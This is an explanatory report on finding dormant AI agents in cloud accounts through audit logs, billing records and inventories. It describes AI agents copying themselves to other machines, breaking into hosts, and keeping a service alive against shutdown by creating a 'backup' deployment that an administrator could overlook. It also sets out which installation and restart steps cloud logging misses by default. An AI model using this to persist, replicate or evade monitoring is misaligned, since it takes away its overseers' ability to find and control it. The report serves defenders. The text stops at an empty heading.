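# Finding dormant AI agents through cloud audit logs, billing records and asset inventories

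## What a dormant AI agent keeps in a cloud account

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, acting on files, websites or other software with little human supervision. A dormant agent is not running a model but keeps what it needs to start again. Many agents are hosted in the cloud, on computers that a company rents from a firm such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and a dormant one can sit unused in a cloud account for months. A team may have built the agent and forgotten it, or an intruder may have put it there. The case that worries AI safety researchers most is an agent that copied itself into the account. Logs of actions, bills for usage and inventories of what exists in the account can help an administrator find a dormant agent. How much they help depends on what the agent leaves in the account while dormant.

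### Agents and dormancy

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can make plans, adapt as it works through multi-step tasks, and interact with its environment, for example by creating files or delegating work to other agents. A model on its own only takes an input and returns an output. The rest comes from the software around it, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "scaffolding" and which connects the model to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface. A survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), describes an agent at time *t* as parameters θ (the weights, billions of numbers that the model acquired in training) and a scaffold Σ, which comprises prompts *p*, memory *m*, tools *T* and control logic *g*, including any scheduling.

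Nearly everything on that list can be stored on disk. Dormancy is possible because an agent loses nothing when its model stops running, as long as the files survive.

Waiting is a normal part of how an agent runs, so a long wait is no evidence of bad intent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes an execution loop that begins when the agent waits for an event. The agent then fetches the relevant context and memory, assembles a prompt, calls the model, runs any tool calls in the model's output, and continues until it meets a stopping condition, after which it waits again. In *ReLiveGym* (2026), a test environment for long-lived agents, an agent can call a sleep tool, write its own program to watch for events, or wake on a cron schedule (a timetable for recurring jobs) to which it can add wake-up times. *Synergy* (2026), a design for a general-purpose agent, stores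 "agenda items" that a clock or an event triggers.

Two conditions define dormancy fairly clearly. The agent does no inference (it does not run its model), and it still has the means to restart. An agent is switched off when someone has removed the means of starting it, for example by deleting its schedule. Its files may remain, but they do nothing until a person intervenes. Deletion removes the files and credentials as well. A slow agent still runs its model, but rarely. For example, it might call a model for ten seconds on the first of each month, and somebody pays for each call. If the same monthly job only checks whether some condition holds and exits without calling the model, the agent is dormant.

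### What a restart requires

A dormant agent's footprint is everything it keeps in the account. To restart without outside help, it needs code and memory, credentials, a trigger, and either a model or access to one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly describes persistence in agents generally as a bundle of separate things, including stored memories, stored procedures and retained permission to act, and says that people who describe an agent should report them "object by object". An investigator has to look for each of these things separately because each turns up in a different place.

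An agent's code and memory are small and look like any other text files. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. They found that the agents saved what they had learned in six forms, including new text files, log files, changes to Python code and changes to the files that set out the agent's character and skills. The Shanghai AI Laboratory team concluded that scattering memory this way makes it much harder to monitor.

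Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let the agent act. They belong to a non-human identity, which is an account used by software rather than a person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a useful record of an agent's identity would specify the particular agent, its operator, the human or process that authorized it, its tools, the scope of its authority and the period for which that authority is valid. An ordinary service account's name and permissions supply only part of this information, so someone who finds the account a year later can see its permissions but may not be able to tell who owns it.

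The trigger is the schedule, web request or other event that starts the agent again. The cloud provider's scheduling service can start the agent at a set time, so the agent needs no running process until then.

The model makes the largest difference to the size of the footprint. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with 122 billion parameters. Its weights came to about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per parameter. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters, such as the version of Kimi K2 that Liu and colleagues tested, fills about a terabyte. Weights stored at higher numerical precision take up more. The agent needs no graphics processors (GPUs) while dormant, but to run again it must also find a machine with enough of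 them. The 122-billion-parameter model needs two high-end GPUs, at a total of $5 to $8 an hour by Air and colleagues' estimate.

An agent that calls a hosted model, one that runs on its maker's servers and answers requests over the internet, stores no weights. It keeps a key, a string of characters that identifies the paying customer, and everything it stores may come to a few kilobytes. But the agent depends on the company that runs the model. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, chose mainly open models because an agent that relies on an OpenAI model stops, along with every copy of it, if OpenAI shuts down the server behind that model. The model company can also cancel the key.

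An agent built on an open-weight model could lie dormant with a small footprint and no key, because it can download the weights again when it restarts. In a minority of Air and colleagues' successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from the public repository Hugging Face without prompting. To restart, however, the dormant agent would have to make a very large download and rent GPUs, which is hard to miss in an account that does no machine learning, if anyone is watching for it.

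### Experiments on self-replication

The idea that an agent might install itself comes from experiments in which models copied agents to new machines. In a 2025 study, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University told 32 AI systems to replicate onto a second machine they could reach, and gave each ten trials. A trial counted as a success only if the copy ran separately from the original and responded to requests. Eleven systems succeeded, including one with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer.

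Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, tested whether an agent could also break into the machine it copied a model to. In a single prompt, they told the agent to exploit a vulnerable web application, extract login credentials and deploy a working copy of a model and its scaffold on the machine behind the application. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts (29 of 36), GPT-5.4 and the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B in 33% each, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 19%. Some models refused often, and over all runs GPT-5.4's rate drops to about 15% and the larger Qwen model's to 7%. The Claude and GPT figures are for installing Qwen's weights, because those models cannot copy their own, which their makers keep on company servers.

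In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. The targets were easy to attack. Each had a single planted flaw, no defensive software and login credentials stored where a real application would rarely keep them, and the agent's prompt included its target's address.

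The agents in Liu and colleagues' replication test had no instruction to copy themselves. Each ran as a service on a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines managed by software that starts and stops programs on them) and was told to keep the service available while an automated process kept shrinking it. A trial counted as a full success if the agent created a new, separate deployment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70% of trials, but 14 of the 21 model variants never did. Many of those 14 kept enlarging the deployment that the process was shrinking. All 21 variants date from 2024 to mid-2025, so the results probably understate what current models can do. One successful agent reused the old deployment's name with "backup" added to the end, and an administrator reading a list of deployments might well have overlooked it.

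*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine) driven by a model small enough to run on one GPU. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the researchers ran the worm fifteen times for seven days on an isolated network of 33 deliberately vulnerable machines, and it copied itself to 20.4 of them on average. They did not try to make it hide.

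Researchers disagree about how strong this evidence is. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "Speculative", their lowest grade, because the two studies they assessed conflict. However, their review only covers systems up to mid-2025, so it excludes the models with which Palisade got its highest rates. Models that can replicate also may not try to. Air and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts at replication in its own evaluations, even as the measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

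The experiments are at best indirect evidence about dormancy. They test copying, and the replication trials counted as successes when the copy was running. None of them left a copy inactive for months to see whether it would restart or whether someone would find it first. Air and colleagues expect to detect a replicating agent by large file transfers, unusual GPU activity, new model-serving processes and network scanning. A copy that has finished installing but has not started running produces none of these signs.

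As of October 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of a dormant self-replicating agent. The nearest real case was an active agent, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026). Symantec's researchers set up a decoy AI service and captured the instructions of an agent that searched the internet for exposed models and used them, at their owners' expense, to scan for targets, steal credentials and reinfect machines. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) reports that Anthropic has since warned that self-replicating AI is coming soon, but considers the threat less novel than it seems.

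### The account and its records

A cloud provider is the firm that owns the computers, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. The customer rents from the provider through an account, and charges and permissions are tied to that account. A resource is anything the customer creates in the account, such as a storage bucket full of files, a virtual machine, or a function, which is a short program that the provider runs on demand. Most resources belong to a region, a group of data centres in one part of the world. One account can have resources in many regions, including some that its owner never looks at. An identity is a person or piece of software that can act in the account, within the permissions the customer has granted.

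Identities act through two interfaces. The control plane is for creating, changing and deleting resources, and the data plane is for using them. For example, creating a bucket or a function is a control-plane action, while reading a file in the bucket or running the function is a data-plane action. Providers log the two differently. AWS's guide to its audit log, *How CloudTrail works*, describes a per-region history of management events (log entries for control-plane actions) that every account has from the start. Customers have to set up the collection of data events, the entries for data-plane actions.

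An audit log records who did what and when. A bill shows how much of each service the account used over a period and what it cost. An asset inventory lists the resources that exist at a given time, with their settings. Installing an agent creates a burst of events in the audit log, but few or none may follow while it is dormant. Its stored files keep adding to billed usage for as long as they exist, even if nobody reads them, and its function, schedule and identity remain in the account until someone removes them.

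### A running example

Imagine a company with a single cloud account. On day 0 someone, or some program, with permission to create resources installs the following:

- a storage bucket that holds one terabyte of model weights
- a small function, a few kilobytes of code, with a schedule that starts it once a month
- an identity for the function, with permission to read the bucket and to rent a machine with GPUs

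For the next 14 months, about 425 days, the function starts once a month, checks whether some condition holds, finds that it does not, and exits within seconds. The agent is dormant throughout because no GPU machine exists and no model runs. A smaller model would take up less space in the bucket, but everything else would be the same. If the agent called a hosted model instead, it would need only the function, the schedule, the identity and a key, and no bucket.

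## What audit logs record when an agent is installed and while it is inactive

Setting up the agent in the running example takes fewer than a dozen requests to the cloud provider, plus the upload of the weights. AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, records most of the setup automatically, but it records the upload and the monthly runs only if the customer has turned on extra logging, which AWS charges for. An administrator can therefore search the log for the setup requests, but a lack of entries does not prove that nothing ran.

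### The parts of a log entry

CloudTrail records requests to AWS's application programming interface (API), the set of commands for operating the cloud. People using AWS's web console also send API requests, so their actions appear in the same log as those of programs. CloudTrail also records a few events that are not API requests, such as sign-ins.

A sample entry in AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* describes a made-up user, Mary Major, who starts logging on a "trail", a setting that copies log entries to a storage bucket. These are its main fields:

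| Question | Field | Value in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | `userIdentity` | The user Mary_Major, her account number and the ID of her access key |
| Which action? | `eventSource` and `eventName` | StartLogging, in the CloudTrail service |
| Which resource? | `requestParameters` (some entries also have `resources`) | The trail named myTrail |
| From where? | `sourceIPAddress` and `userAgent` | The address 192.0.2.0, using AWS's command-line tool |
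| When? | `eventTime` | 19 July 2023, 21:33:41 UTC |
| With what result? | `errorCode` and `responseElements` | No error, and no data in the response |

The `awsRegion` field gives the region that received the request, here us-east-1. The entry also shows that Mary Major's session began about 22 minutes before the request and that she had not used multi-factor authentication.

The identity field shows whose credentials the requester used. If an AI agent used Mary Major's key, the entry would name her, and an investigator would have to look for a difference in the address, the software or the timing. Programs often act through a role, a set of permissions that they take on for a limited time, and their entries show the role and the session. The function in the running example runs under a role, so any request it makes to AWS will carry that role's name. An investigator can use that name to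 trace something the function does in month 14 back to the entries from day 0, if those still exist.

A log entry has an error code only if the request failed. In a sample entry from AWS's guide to logging for Lambda, its service for running functions, a user requests the details of a function in another account and gets the error code "AccessDenied". Refusals like this are worth reading because an intruder who doesn't know what a stolen key permits may have to find out by trying.

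Some entries are incomplete or late. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, CloudTrail normally leaves out the request parameters if they exceed 100 kilobytes, and it adds a note to entries that arrived late or that it has since corrected. Entries in the log files are also in no particular order, so anyone reconstructing an installation has to sort them by time first.

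### Types of event and their defaults

CloudTrail logs management events, one of its four event types, by default. These include changes to resources and many requests that only read settings, such as listing all the functions in a region.

CloudTrail does not record data events by default, according to AWS's *What are the differences between data events and management events in CloudTrail?* Customers have to choose which types of resource to cover and pay for the entries, which can be very numerous. The available types now include several parts of Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for hosting AI agents, among them the runtime, the browser and the code interpreter. So even on AWS's own agent service, CloudTrail records much of the detail of an agent's activity only if the customer has turned on data events.

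Lambda can start a function whenever something arrives in a message queue or a database stream. If that connection breaks, for example because somebody has deleted the queue, Lambda can disable the trigger. CloudTrail doesn't normally log data events by default, but it does log this one for three such services. An abandoned agent with this kind of trigger might therefore leave a log entry when the trigger stops working.

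Network activity events cover API requests that pass through a private connection between a customer's cloud network and an AWS service, including requests that the connection's policy blocks. They are off by default. They would record activity from the running example only if the function or the GPU machine were inside such a network and the customer had turned them on for the relevant services.

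Insights events, which CloudTrail derives from the other entries, are also off by default. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail Insights* (2025), CloudTrail calculates an account's normal rate of API calls and errors, then generates an event when the current rate departs from it. A function that runs once a month hardly changes these rates, and neither do the few requests that install it. Insights is more likely to detect an agent that has restarted and is making many requests, or one that keeps getting errors because it lacks permissions.

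### The running example in the log

The table below follows the running example from installation on day 0 to a restart in month 14, assuming that the company uses AWS and the installer set the schedule with EventBridge, AWS's event-routing service.

| Step | Actions in the log | Does CloudTrail record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Create the bucket | CreateBucket | By default |
| Upload the weights | PutObject | Only if the customer turns on data events for storage |
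| Create the role and give it permissions | CreateRole, then AttachRolePolicy or PutRolePolicy | By default |
| Create the function | CreateFunction | By default, but without the code |
| Create the schedule and connect it to the function | PutRule, PutTargets, AddPermission | By default |
| Files sit in the bucket unread | None | No |
| The function runs each month | Invoke | Only if the customer turns on data events for functions |
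| The function rents a GPU machine | RunInstances | By default |
| The machine reads the weights | GetObject | Only if the customer turns on data events for storage |
| The model runs on the machine | None | No |

Day 0 produces about seven management events, probably within a few minutes of each other and with the same access key. The entry for the function shows its name and role. AWS leaves out the code and the environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts and where developers often put keys for outside services. This protects customers' secrets, but it also makes the entry for a dormant agent look much like one for a nightly backup, so an investigator has to open the function to tell which it is.

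The entry for the schedule is more informative. AWS's guide to logging for EventBridge states that every EventBridge request except the two that send events is a management event, and its sample entry for PutRule includes a field for the schedule. In the running example, that field should contain a monthly schedule. AWS also has a separate service, EventBridge Scheduler, and AWS's *Amazon EventBridge Scheduler events* lists its entries under a different source, `scheduler.amazonaws.com`. A search for suspicious schedules should cover both services.

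Uploading the weights is by far the largest part of the installation, and CloudTrail does not record it by default. If a customer logs data events for storage, CloudTrail records at least one entry for each file. Logging every read and write in a busy account can be expensive, so many customers log only the buckets that hold sensitive data, which would miss a new bucket that nobody knows about. Logging data events for all buckets, including future ones, would record the upload.

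#### The inactive months

The function runs 14 times before the restart. According to AWS's *How do I see who invoked my Lambda function?*, CloudTrail does not log these runs by default. Once a customer turns the logging on, each run produces an entry with the caller's identity, the time and the function's name. AWS's sample entry also includes the version of the function that ran. Customers can limit the logging to a single function, which costs little and works well if they already suspect that function, but to catch an unknown one they have to log them all. Prowler, a tool that scans accounts for risky settings, has a check for whether this logging is on, *Lambda function Invoke API calls are recorded by CloudTrail*, but rates its absence as low severity. That rating may suit most companies, but it is too low for one that is worried about dormant agents.

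A run may leave indirect traces even with the default settings. Before the function can act, the Lambda service has to obtain temporary credentials for the function's role, and these requests can appear in CloudTrail as "AssumeRole" entries. It is unclear from AWS's Lambda logging guide whether every run produces one. An investigator should search for AssumeRole entries that involve the function's role, but should not conclude from their absence that the function never ran.

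What CloudTrail records also depends on what the function does when it runs. If it requests a list of the machines in the account, CloudTrail logs the request by default because it is a management event. If it reads a file in a bucket, CloudTrail logs the read only if the customer has turned on logging for data events. If it loads a page on an outside website, CloudTrail doesn't record the visit because the function made no request to AWS's API, so the customer would need network traffic logs to see it.

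The stored files may soon leave slightly more evidence. From 21 December 2026, AWS plans to log lifecycle actions for customers who already log data events for storage on a trail. Lifecycle rules automatically delete old files or move them to cheaper storage, so a bucket of weights could generate an entry even if nobody has opened it, but only if the bucket has such a rule.

Other software may also produce entries about the agent. AWS's inventory and security tools regularly read the settings of functions and roles. *Investigating Persistence Mechanisms in AWS* (2026), a guide from the security company Rapid7, filters out requests from three of these tools as common noise in its example searches. In an account that uses such tools, a search for the dormant function's name might return dozens of entries, all from tools reading its settings.

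#### The restart

In month 14 the condition holds and the function rents a GPU machine. CloudTrail logs this by default, recording the function's role, the machine type and the region. The role has never created anything before, so the entry is very unusual, and an alert on it would probably reveal the agent within minutes.

The machine then reads a terabyte of weights, which CloudTrail records only as data events. If the bucket uses a key from AWS's key management service, reading the weights may also produce "Decrypt" entries in the default logs, because AWS's *Logging management events* classifies requests to encrypt and decrypt with that service as management events. Once the model is running inside the machine, CloudTrail records only the requests it makes to AWS.

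An agent that calls a hosted model outside AWS does not rent a GPU machine, so the log lacks what would have been its most conspicuous entry. The function starts as it does every month, but this time it sends a request to the model company. By default, CloudTrail would show the restart only once the agent began to act in the account. Logging function runs only partly solves this, because the entry for the run that restarts the agent looks like the entries for the runs that did nothing. The customer would have to notice that the function had started to run more often or make new kinds of request.

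A message could also trigger the agent instead of a schedule. In May, AWS (2026) introduced optional logging for requests that send events to EventBridge, including the sender's identity and address. CloudTrail delivers each entry only to the account that made the request, so if a program in another company's account sends the event that activates the agent, the customer's log won't show that request. The log should still show the earlier change that let the other account send events, because that change is a management event. Administrators can also review such permissions at any time.

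### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud divides its audit logs similarly, but one of the boundaries differs. According to its *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, Admin Activity logs record changes to resources and permissions, such as the creation of a virtual machine. System Event logs record changes made by Google's systems, such as automatically adding machines to meet demand. Google always writes both, and customers cannot turn them off. Policy Denied logs, which record refusals under a security policy, are also on by default. Data Access logs record the use of data and are off until the customer enables them, except for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

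The running example would look much the same on Google Cloud as on AWS. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* classifies creating a bucket as Admin Activity and uploading or reading files as Data Access. By default, the logs would record the creation of the new bucket but not the upload of the terabyte of weights.

AWS and Google Cloud differ mainly in how they log requests that only read settings. Google classes these as Data Access, which it does not log by default, whereas CloudTrail logs many of them as management events. If an intruder spent an hour listing a company's buckets and checking their permissions before installing anything, the default logs would probably record this on AWS but not on Google Cloud.

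Even with Data Access logging turned on, Google's storage audit logs do not track access to public files or changes made by lifecycle rules. Google recommends its separate storage usage logs for both cases. An administrator with the ordinary log-viewing role also cannot see Data Access entries in their standard location, and could wrongly conclude from a search that nobody has read the weights.

Google Cloud offers servers that let AI agents use its services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. These servers write Data Access logs only if the customer has enabled them, so a company that lets agents work through MCP would do well to turn on the logs before it needs to consult them.

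Microsoft Azure's activity log automatically records when resources are created, changed or deleted. Like Google Cloud's default log, it leaves out requests that only read settings. Use of a resource, such as reading a stored file, is recorded in separate resource logs, which Azure collects only after the customer sets up a destination for them. An investigator may also have to look for the agent's identity in the separate audit and sign-in logs of Microsoft Entra ID, the service that manages identities for Azure.

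### Searching CloudTrail's built-in history

Every AWS account has a free, searchable event history in the CloudTrail console. It is the obvious place to start, and customers who have never set up a trail may have no other record of events. Nobody can edit its entries, and changes to a customer's trails do not affect it, so it remains useful even if an intruder has tampered with other logging.

However, CloudTrail event history is a poor tool for finding something whose name and location are unknown. As AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* explains, a search covers one account and one region, and can filter by only one attribute and a date range. An administrator who wants to know whether a user named Mary Major created any functions can search for her name or for function creation, but not both. They can read through the results of one of those searches, or download the events,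 up to 200,000 per file, and filter them with other software.

The limit of one region per search is a bigger problem, because a dormant agent may well be in a region that the company never uses. A company with ten accounts and twenty regions available in each would need 200 searches to find new functions everywhere, and another 200 to find new schedules. CloudTrail also adds a version date to the event name for creating a function, "CreateFunction20150331", so a script that looks for exactly "CreateFunction" will find nothing.

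The history also contains only management events. Function runs are data events, so even when a customer has turned on logging for them, CloudTrail delivers them to the trail's storage bucket or another destination the customer has chosen, not to the history. The history covers only the last 90 days, so by month 14 it no longer includes the entries from day 0.

A trail that covers all regions and all of a company's accounts solves most of these problems, as long as somebody set it up before the agent was installed. Customers can then search its files with Athena, an AWS service that runs database queries on stored files. AWS's documentation has long recommended CloudTrail Lake for searches across several attributes, regions and accounts, but AWS's *CloudTrail Lake availability change* announced that Lake would close to new customers on 31 May 2026. Companies that already use Lake can continue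 to do so, while new customers are directed to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service.

### An intruder's dormant function

A 2025 intrusion left this kind of footprint, although no one has reported that it involved an AI model. Researchers at Datadog Security Labs were searching customers' logs for signs of attack when they found activity from a leaked AWS access key. The key belonged to a user in an organization's management account, which controls all its other accounts. Within 150 minutes, the researchers saw attempts to use the key from five IP addresses.

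During the intrusion, the attacker created a Lambda function named "buckets555" and attached a new policy to its role. They also created a web address that would start the function whenever it received a request. The researchers later found that the function's code could create new users in the account. Revoking the stolen key would not have disabled the function, because it had its own role and anyone who knew the address could start it. Datadog calls this "persistence-as-a-service".

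The function had code, an identity and a trigger, which are most of what a dormant agent needs. It could have stayed idle for months at almost no cost. Datadog does not report whether the attacker used the function, or whether it had created any of the suspicious users that the researchers found.

The attacker made conspicuous changes, which made the case easier to detect. The log recorded several new users with administrator permissions, and a new user called "Secret" in the company's single sign-on system, who later signed in with only a password. The attacker also disconnected six AWS services from the organization, for reasons Datadog could not determine, and extended sessions for Amazon Q Developer, AWS's AI coding assistant, to 90 days. Datadog took the longer sessions as a sign that the attacker meant to use the assistant later.

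Some of the sign-in entries had an address belonging to the messaging company Telegram. Datadog attributes this to the attacker's Telegram bot, which produced sign-in links that Telegram's preview service opened automatically. If so, the address in those entries was correct but belonged to neither the attacker nor anyone working with them. An investigator would have learned little about who was behind the intrusion by looking up the owner of the address.

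Most of the detections Datadog proposes concern the attacker's other activity, such as new or changed login profiles, the attachment of administrator policies, sign-ins from unexpected networks, changes to single sign-on settings and the disconnection of AWS services. Datadog also notes that activity from long-term access keys is generally rare, so any such activity is worth checking. Only one detection would catch the function's own activity, an alert for attempts to create a user from within Lambda. Investigators can recognize these attempts by the text "exec-env/AWS_Lambda" in the log entry's software field.

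That alert works only once the function runs. No detection on the list covers the creation of a function with a web address, even though CloudTrail logs it by default. This is understandable, since developers create such functions so often that alerting on each one would soon overwhelm a security team. But a more careful intruder, or an agent that only installed a single function, would have set off few or none of these alerts until the function ran.

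Rapid7's guide fills part of the gap. It lists the entries that show how somebody connected a function to a trigger. For a web address these are CreateFunctionUrlConfig and AddPermission, or CreateIntegration if the address comes from AWS's API Gateway service. For a schedule or another event they are PutRule and PutTargets. The guide then gives investigators five questions about a suspicious function:

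- Is the function known and authorized?
- What code carried out the suspicious activity?
- Who created the function?
- How did it start?
- What did it do?

If the CloudTrail entries still exist, investigators can usually use them to answer the third question and much of the fourth. To answer the second, they have to read the code, and Rapid7 advises them to check the version that the trigger starts, because a later version of the same function may look harmless. The fifth has no answer yet if the function is dormant. The first depends on the company's records of what it has approved, so a company that has lost track of its functions may not be able to answer it.

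The guide also recommends investigating beyond whatever raised the alarm. If a function contains malicious code, the user who put it there is probably compromised, so investigators should list everything that user did. They should also look for roles that outside accounts can assume, since an intruder can return through such a role without any key from the victim's account. They should check temporary credentials separately, because some keep working after someone deletes the key used to create them.

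This advice is meant for use after an alert. Rapid7 wrote the Lambda part for customers whose monitoring software has flagged activity by a function, and a dormant agent does little or nothing that the software could flag. But a team can use the same steps without waiting for an alert. It can look up who created each function that has a schedule or a web address, and ask that person whether they still need it.

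### Interpreting a lack of entries

CloudTrail records changes and requests, not a list of what exists today. An investigator could in principle reconstruct that list by taking every resource created since the account opened and removing those since deleted, but this requires a complete log from the first day in every region, which few companies have. It is much easier to get a list of current resources from AWS and use the log to find out where the unexplained ones came from.

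When the log has no entries for a function's runs, the investigator first has to check whether CloudTrail was set to record them. Changes to logging are management events. Mary Major's entry, for example, shows when she started logging on her trail. With old enough entries, an investigator can work out when a trail began to cover function runs and in which regions. If the trail covered the function for the whole 14 months and recorded no runs, the function has almost certainly not run. The lack of entries is no evidence either way if nobody ever turned that logging on.

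An entry from the installation is much stronger evidence. It shows which credential was used to create which function, and when, and AWS lets customers check that nobody has altered the log files in a trail's bucket since delivery. It does not show what the function is for, or whether a person, an ordinary script or an AI agent sent the request. In the running example, the log would show a new role with permission to rent machines and a new function scheduled to run monthly. A data science team that retrains a model every month would produce nearly the same entries.

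An alert on the installation comes early enough to prevent harm, but it has to distinguish one new function from all the others that a company's developers create. An alert on the restart is far easier to get right, at least when the restart involves renting GPUs, but by then the agent is already running. In the months between, CloudTrail's default entries contain very little that could trigger an alert.

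## What the bill shows

While the agent in the running example is dormant, its terabyte of weights costs money every hour. AWS has to measure storage to charge for it, so the storage appears on the bill whether or not the customer has turned on logging. The bill also covers the upload and the monthly function runs, which CloudTrail leaves out by default. However, it does not show who installed the agent, and most of the charges are too small to give an accounts department reason to ask about them.

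### How usage becomes a line item

Cloud providers meter each service in its own unit. They measure storage as data multiplied by time. The unit in Google Cloud's *Structure of Detailed data export* is the byte-second, so a terabyte kept in a bucket for an hour is 3.6 quadrillion byte-seconds (10¹² bytes × 3,600 seconds), even if nobody opens a file. AWS charges for functions by the number of requests that start them and by running time multiplied by memory, in gigabyte-seconds. Vantage's *What is AWS Lambda-GB-Second?* explains that AWS counts running time from when something starts the function until its code finishes, to the nearest millisecond. AWS also charges per request for uploading, listing and reading stored files, but not for deleting them, according to *Amazon S3*, the pricing page for its storage service.

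These measurements become usage line items, the rows of a detailed bill. AWS's report has a row for each unique combination of product, usage type and operation. The table shows the most useful fields from AWS's *Line item details* and roughly what they would contain for the running example in a report with daily rows.

| Question | Field | The bucket | The function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which service? | `ProductCode` | Amazon S3 | AWS Lambda |
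| Which resource? | `ResourceId` | The bucket's name | The function's name |
| What kind of usage, and where? | `UsageType` | Storage, often with a code for the region | Requests or gigabyte-seconds, often with a code for the region |
| Which action? | `Operation` | Storing data | Running the function |
| When? | `UsageStartDate` and `UsageEndDate` | Every day for 14 months | One day a month |
| How much? | `UsageAmount` | A day's storage of 1,000 gigabytes | One request and less than one gigabyte-second |
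| At what cost? | `UnblendedCost` | About 77 cents | Zero, or a tiny fraction of a cent |
| Which account? | `UsageAccountId` | The company's account | The company's account |

The bucket would produce about 425 daily rows. The function's rows would fall on only 14 days, a month apart, so an investigator could work out the agent's schedule from the bill alone.

None of these fields contains a user, a role or an access key. AWS's *Create your Cost and Usage Report* recommends using the account number to answer "who used it", but this can't distinguish between users in a company with a single account. To find out who created the bucket, the investigator has to go back to the audit log.

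The resource column is optional. Without it, the agent's terabyte is combined with the data in all other buckets in the same region and storage class. Even with it, AWS leaves the column blank for some kinds of usage, including API requests and data transfers, so the charge for uploading the weights may not be linked to a bucket. The bill would still show the jump in stored data on day 0.

### Invoices, dashboards and exports

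An accounts department usually works from the invoice, which totals the month's charges by service, so the agent's storage would be part of a single sum for all the company's storage. AWS's cost dashboard, Cost Explorer, breaks spending down further, for example by region or usage type, and would show storage charges in a region that the company doesn't normally use. A detailed export contains the line items themselves and is the only one of the three sure to show individual buckets and functions.

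The totals from these sources do not always agree. According to re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer site, the bills page in the console lists data transfer as a separate service, while Cost Explorer and the detailed report include it under the service that caused it. A mismatch between the bills page and Cost Explorer is therefore not a sign of hidden activity.

Customers have to set up detailed billing exports themselves. AWS takes about 24 hours to generate the first report. Google Cloud offers standard and detailed exports, and only the detailed one includes costs for individual resources. It covers storage buckets, functions and Secret Manager, which stores keys and passwords, so an agent's stored key could have its own rows.

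Setting up the billing export late does less harm than setting up a CloudTrail trail late. If a Google Cloud customer stores the export in Google's EU or US multi-region location, Google Cloud fills in the data from the start of the previous month. Otherwise the data begins on the day the customer turns the export on. Either way, a company that starts in month 13 has missed the upload, but the bucket still produces new billing rows. How far back an investigator can look depends on how long the company and the provider keep billing data.

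### What the running example costs

In late September 2026, AWS's list price in its Northern Virginia region was $0.023 per gigabyte per month for standard storage. In S3 Glacier Deep Archive, its coldest and cheapest class, it was $0.00099. For one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) over 14 months, the sums are:

- Standard storage: 1,000 × $0.023 × 14 = $322.00
- Deep Archive: 1,000 × $0.00099 × 14 = $13.86

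The 119-gigabyte model from the Palisade experiments is smaller and would cost about $38 over the same period in standard storage, or $1.65 in Deep Archive.

| Weights | Standard, per month | Standard, 14 months | Deep Archive, per month | Deep Archive, 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | $23.00 | $322.00 | $0.99 | $13.86 |
| 119 gigabytes | $2.74 | $38.32 | $0.12 | $1.65 |
| None (hosted model) | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

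These figures exclude tax and upload charges. AWS also bills 40 kilobytes of extra data for each file in Deep Archive, but this adds almost nothing because weights usually come in a modest number of very large files.

Deep Archive has two features that help an investigator. First, a program has to request a restore before it can read the files. A restore typically takes up to 12 hours and costs $20 per terabyte, or takes up to 48 hours and costs $2.50 per terabyte. The agent would therefore restart slowly, and the restore would add charges for retrieval and for the temporary copy to a bill that had been the same for months. Second, Deep Archive has a minimum storage period of 180 days. If someone deletes the weights after 30 days, AWS still charges for the other 150, so a bill can contain evidence of files that no longer exist.

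The function costs next to nothing. If it has 128 megabytes of memory and runs for five seconds, each run uses 0.125 × 5 = 0.625 gigabyte-seconds. AWS gives every customer one million requests and 400,000 gigabyte-seconds of function time free each month, enough for 640,000 such runs if the account runs no other functions. If other functions have already used up the allowance, the 14 requests cost $0.0000028 in total, plus a similarly negligible charge for running time. The request charge is based on a Lambda rate of $0.20 per million requests, as given by CloudZero, a company that sells cost-tracking software. AWS does not charge for the identity.

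An extra $23 a month is easier to notice on a small bill. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. An extra $23 would more than double that bill, and the owner would probably want to know why. *Bedrock and a hard place* (Speed, 2026) reports on a customer with $675.07 of ordinary infrastructure charges in a month, and $23 would be about 3.4% of that. For a company that spends $50,000 a month, it would be less than 0.05%, and the Deep Archive charge would be smaller than the rounding in most budget reports.

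### Usage within a free allowance

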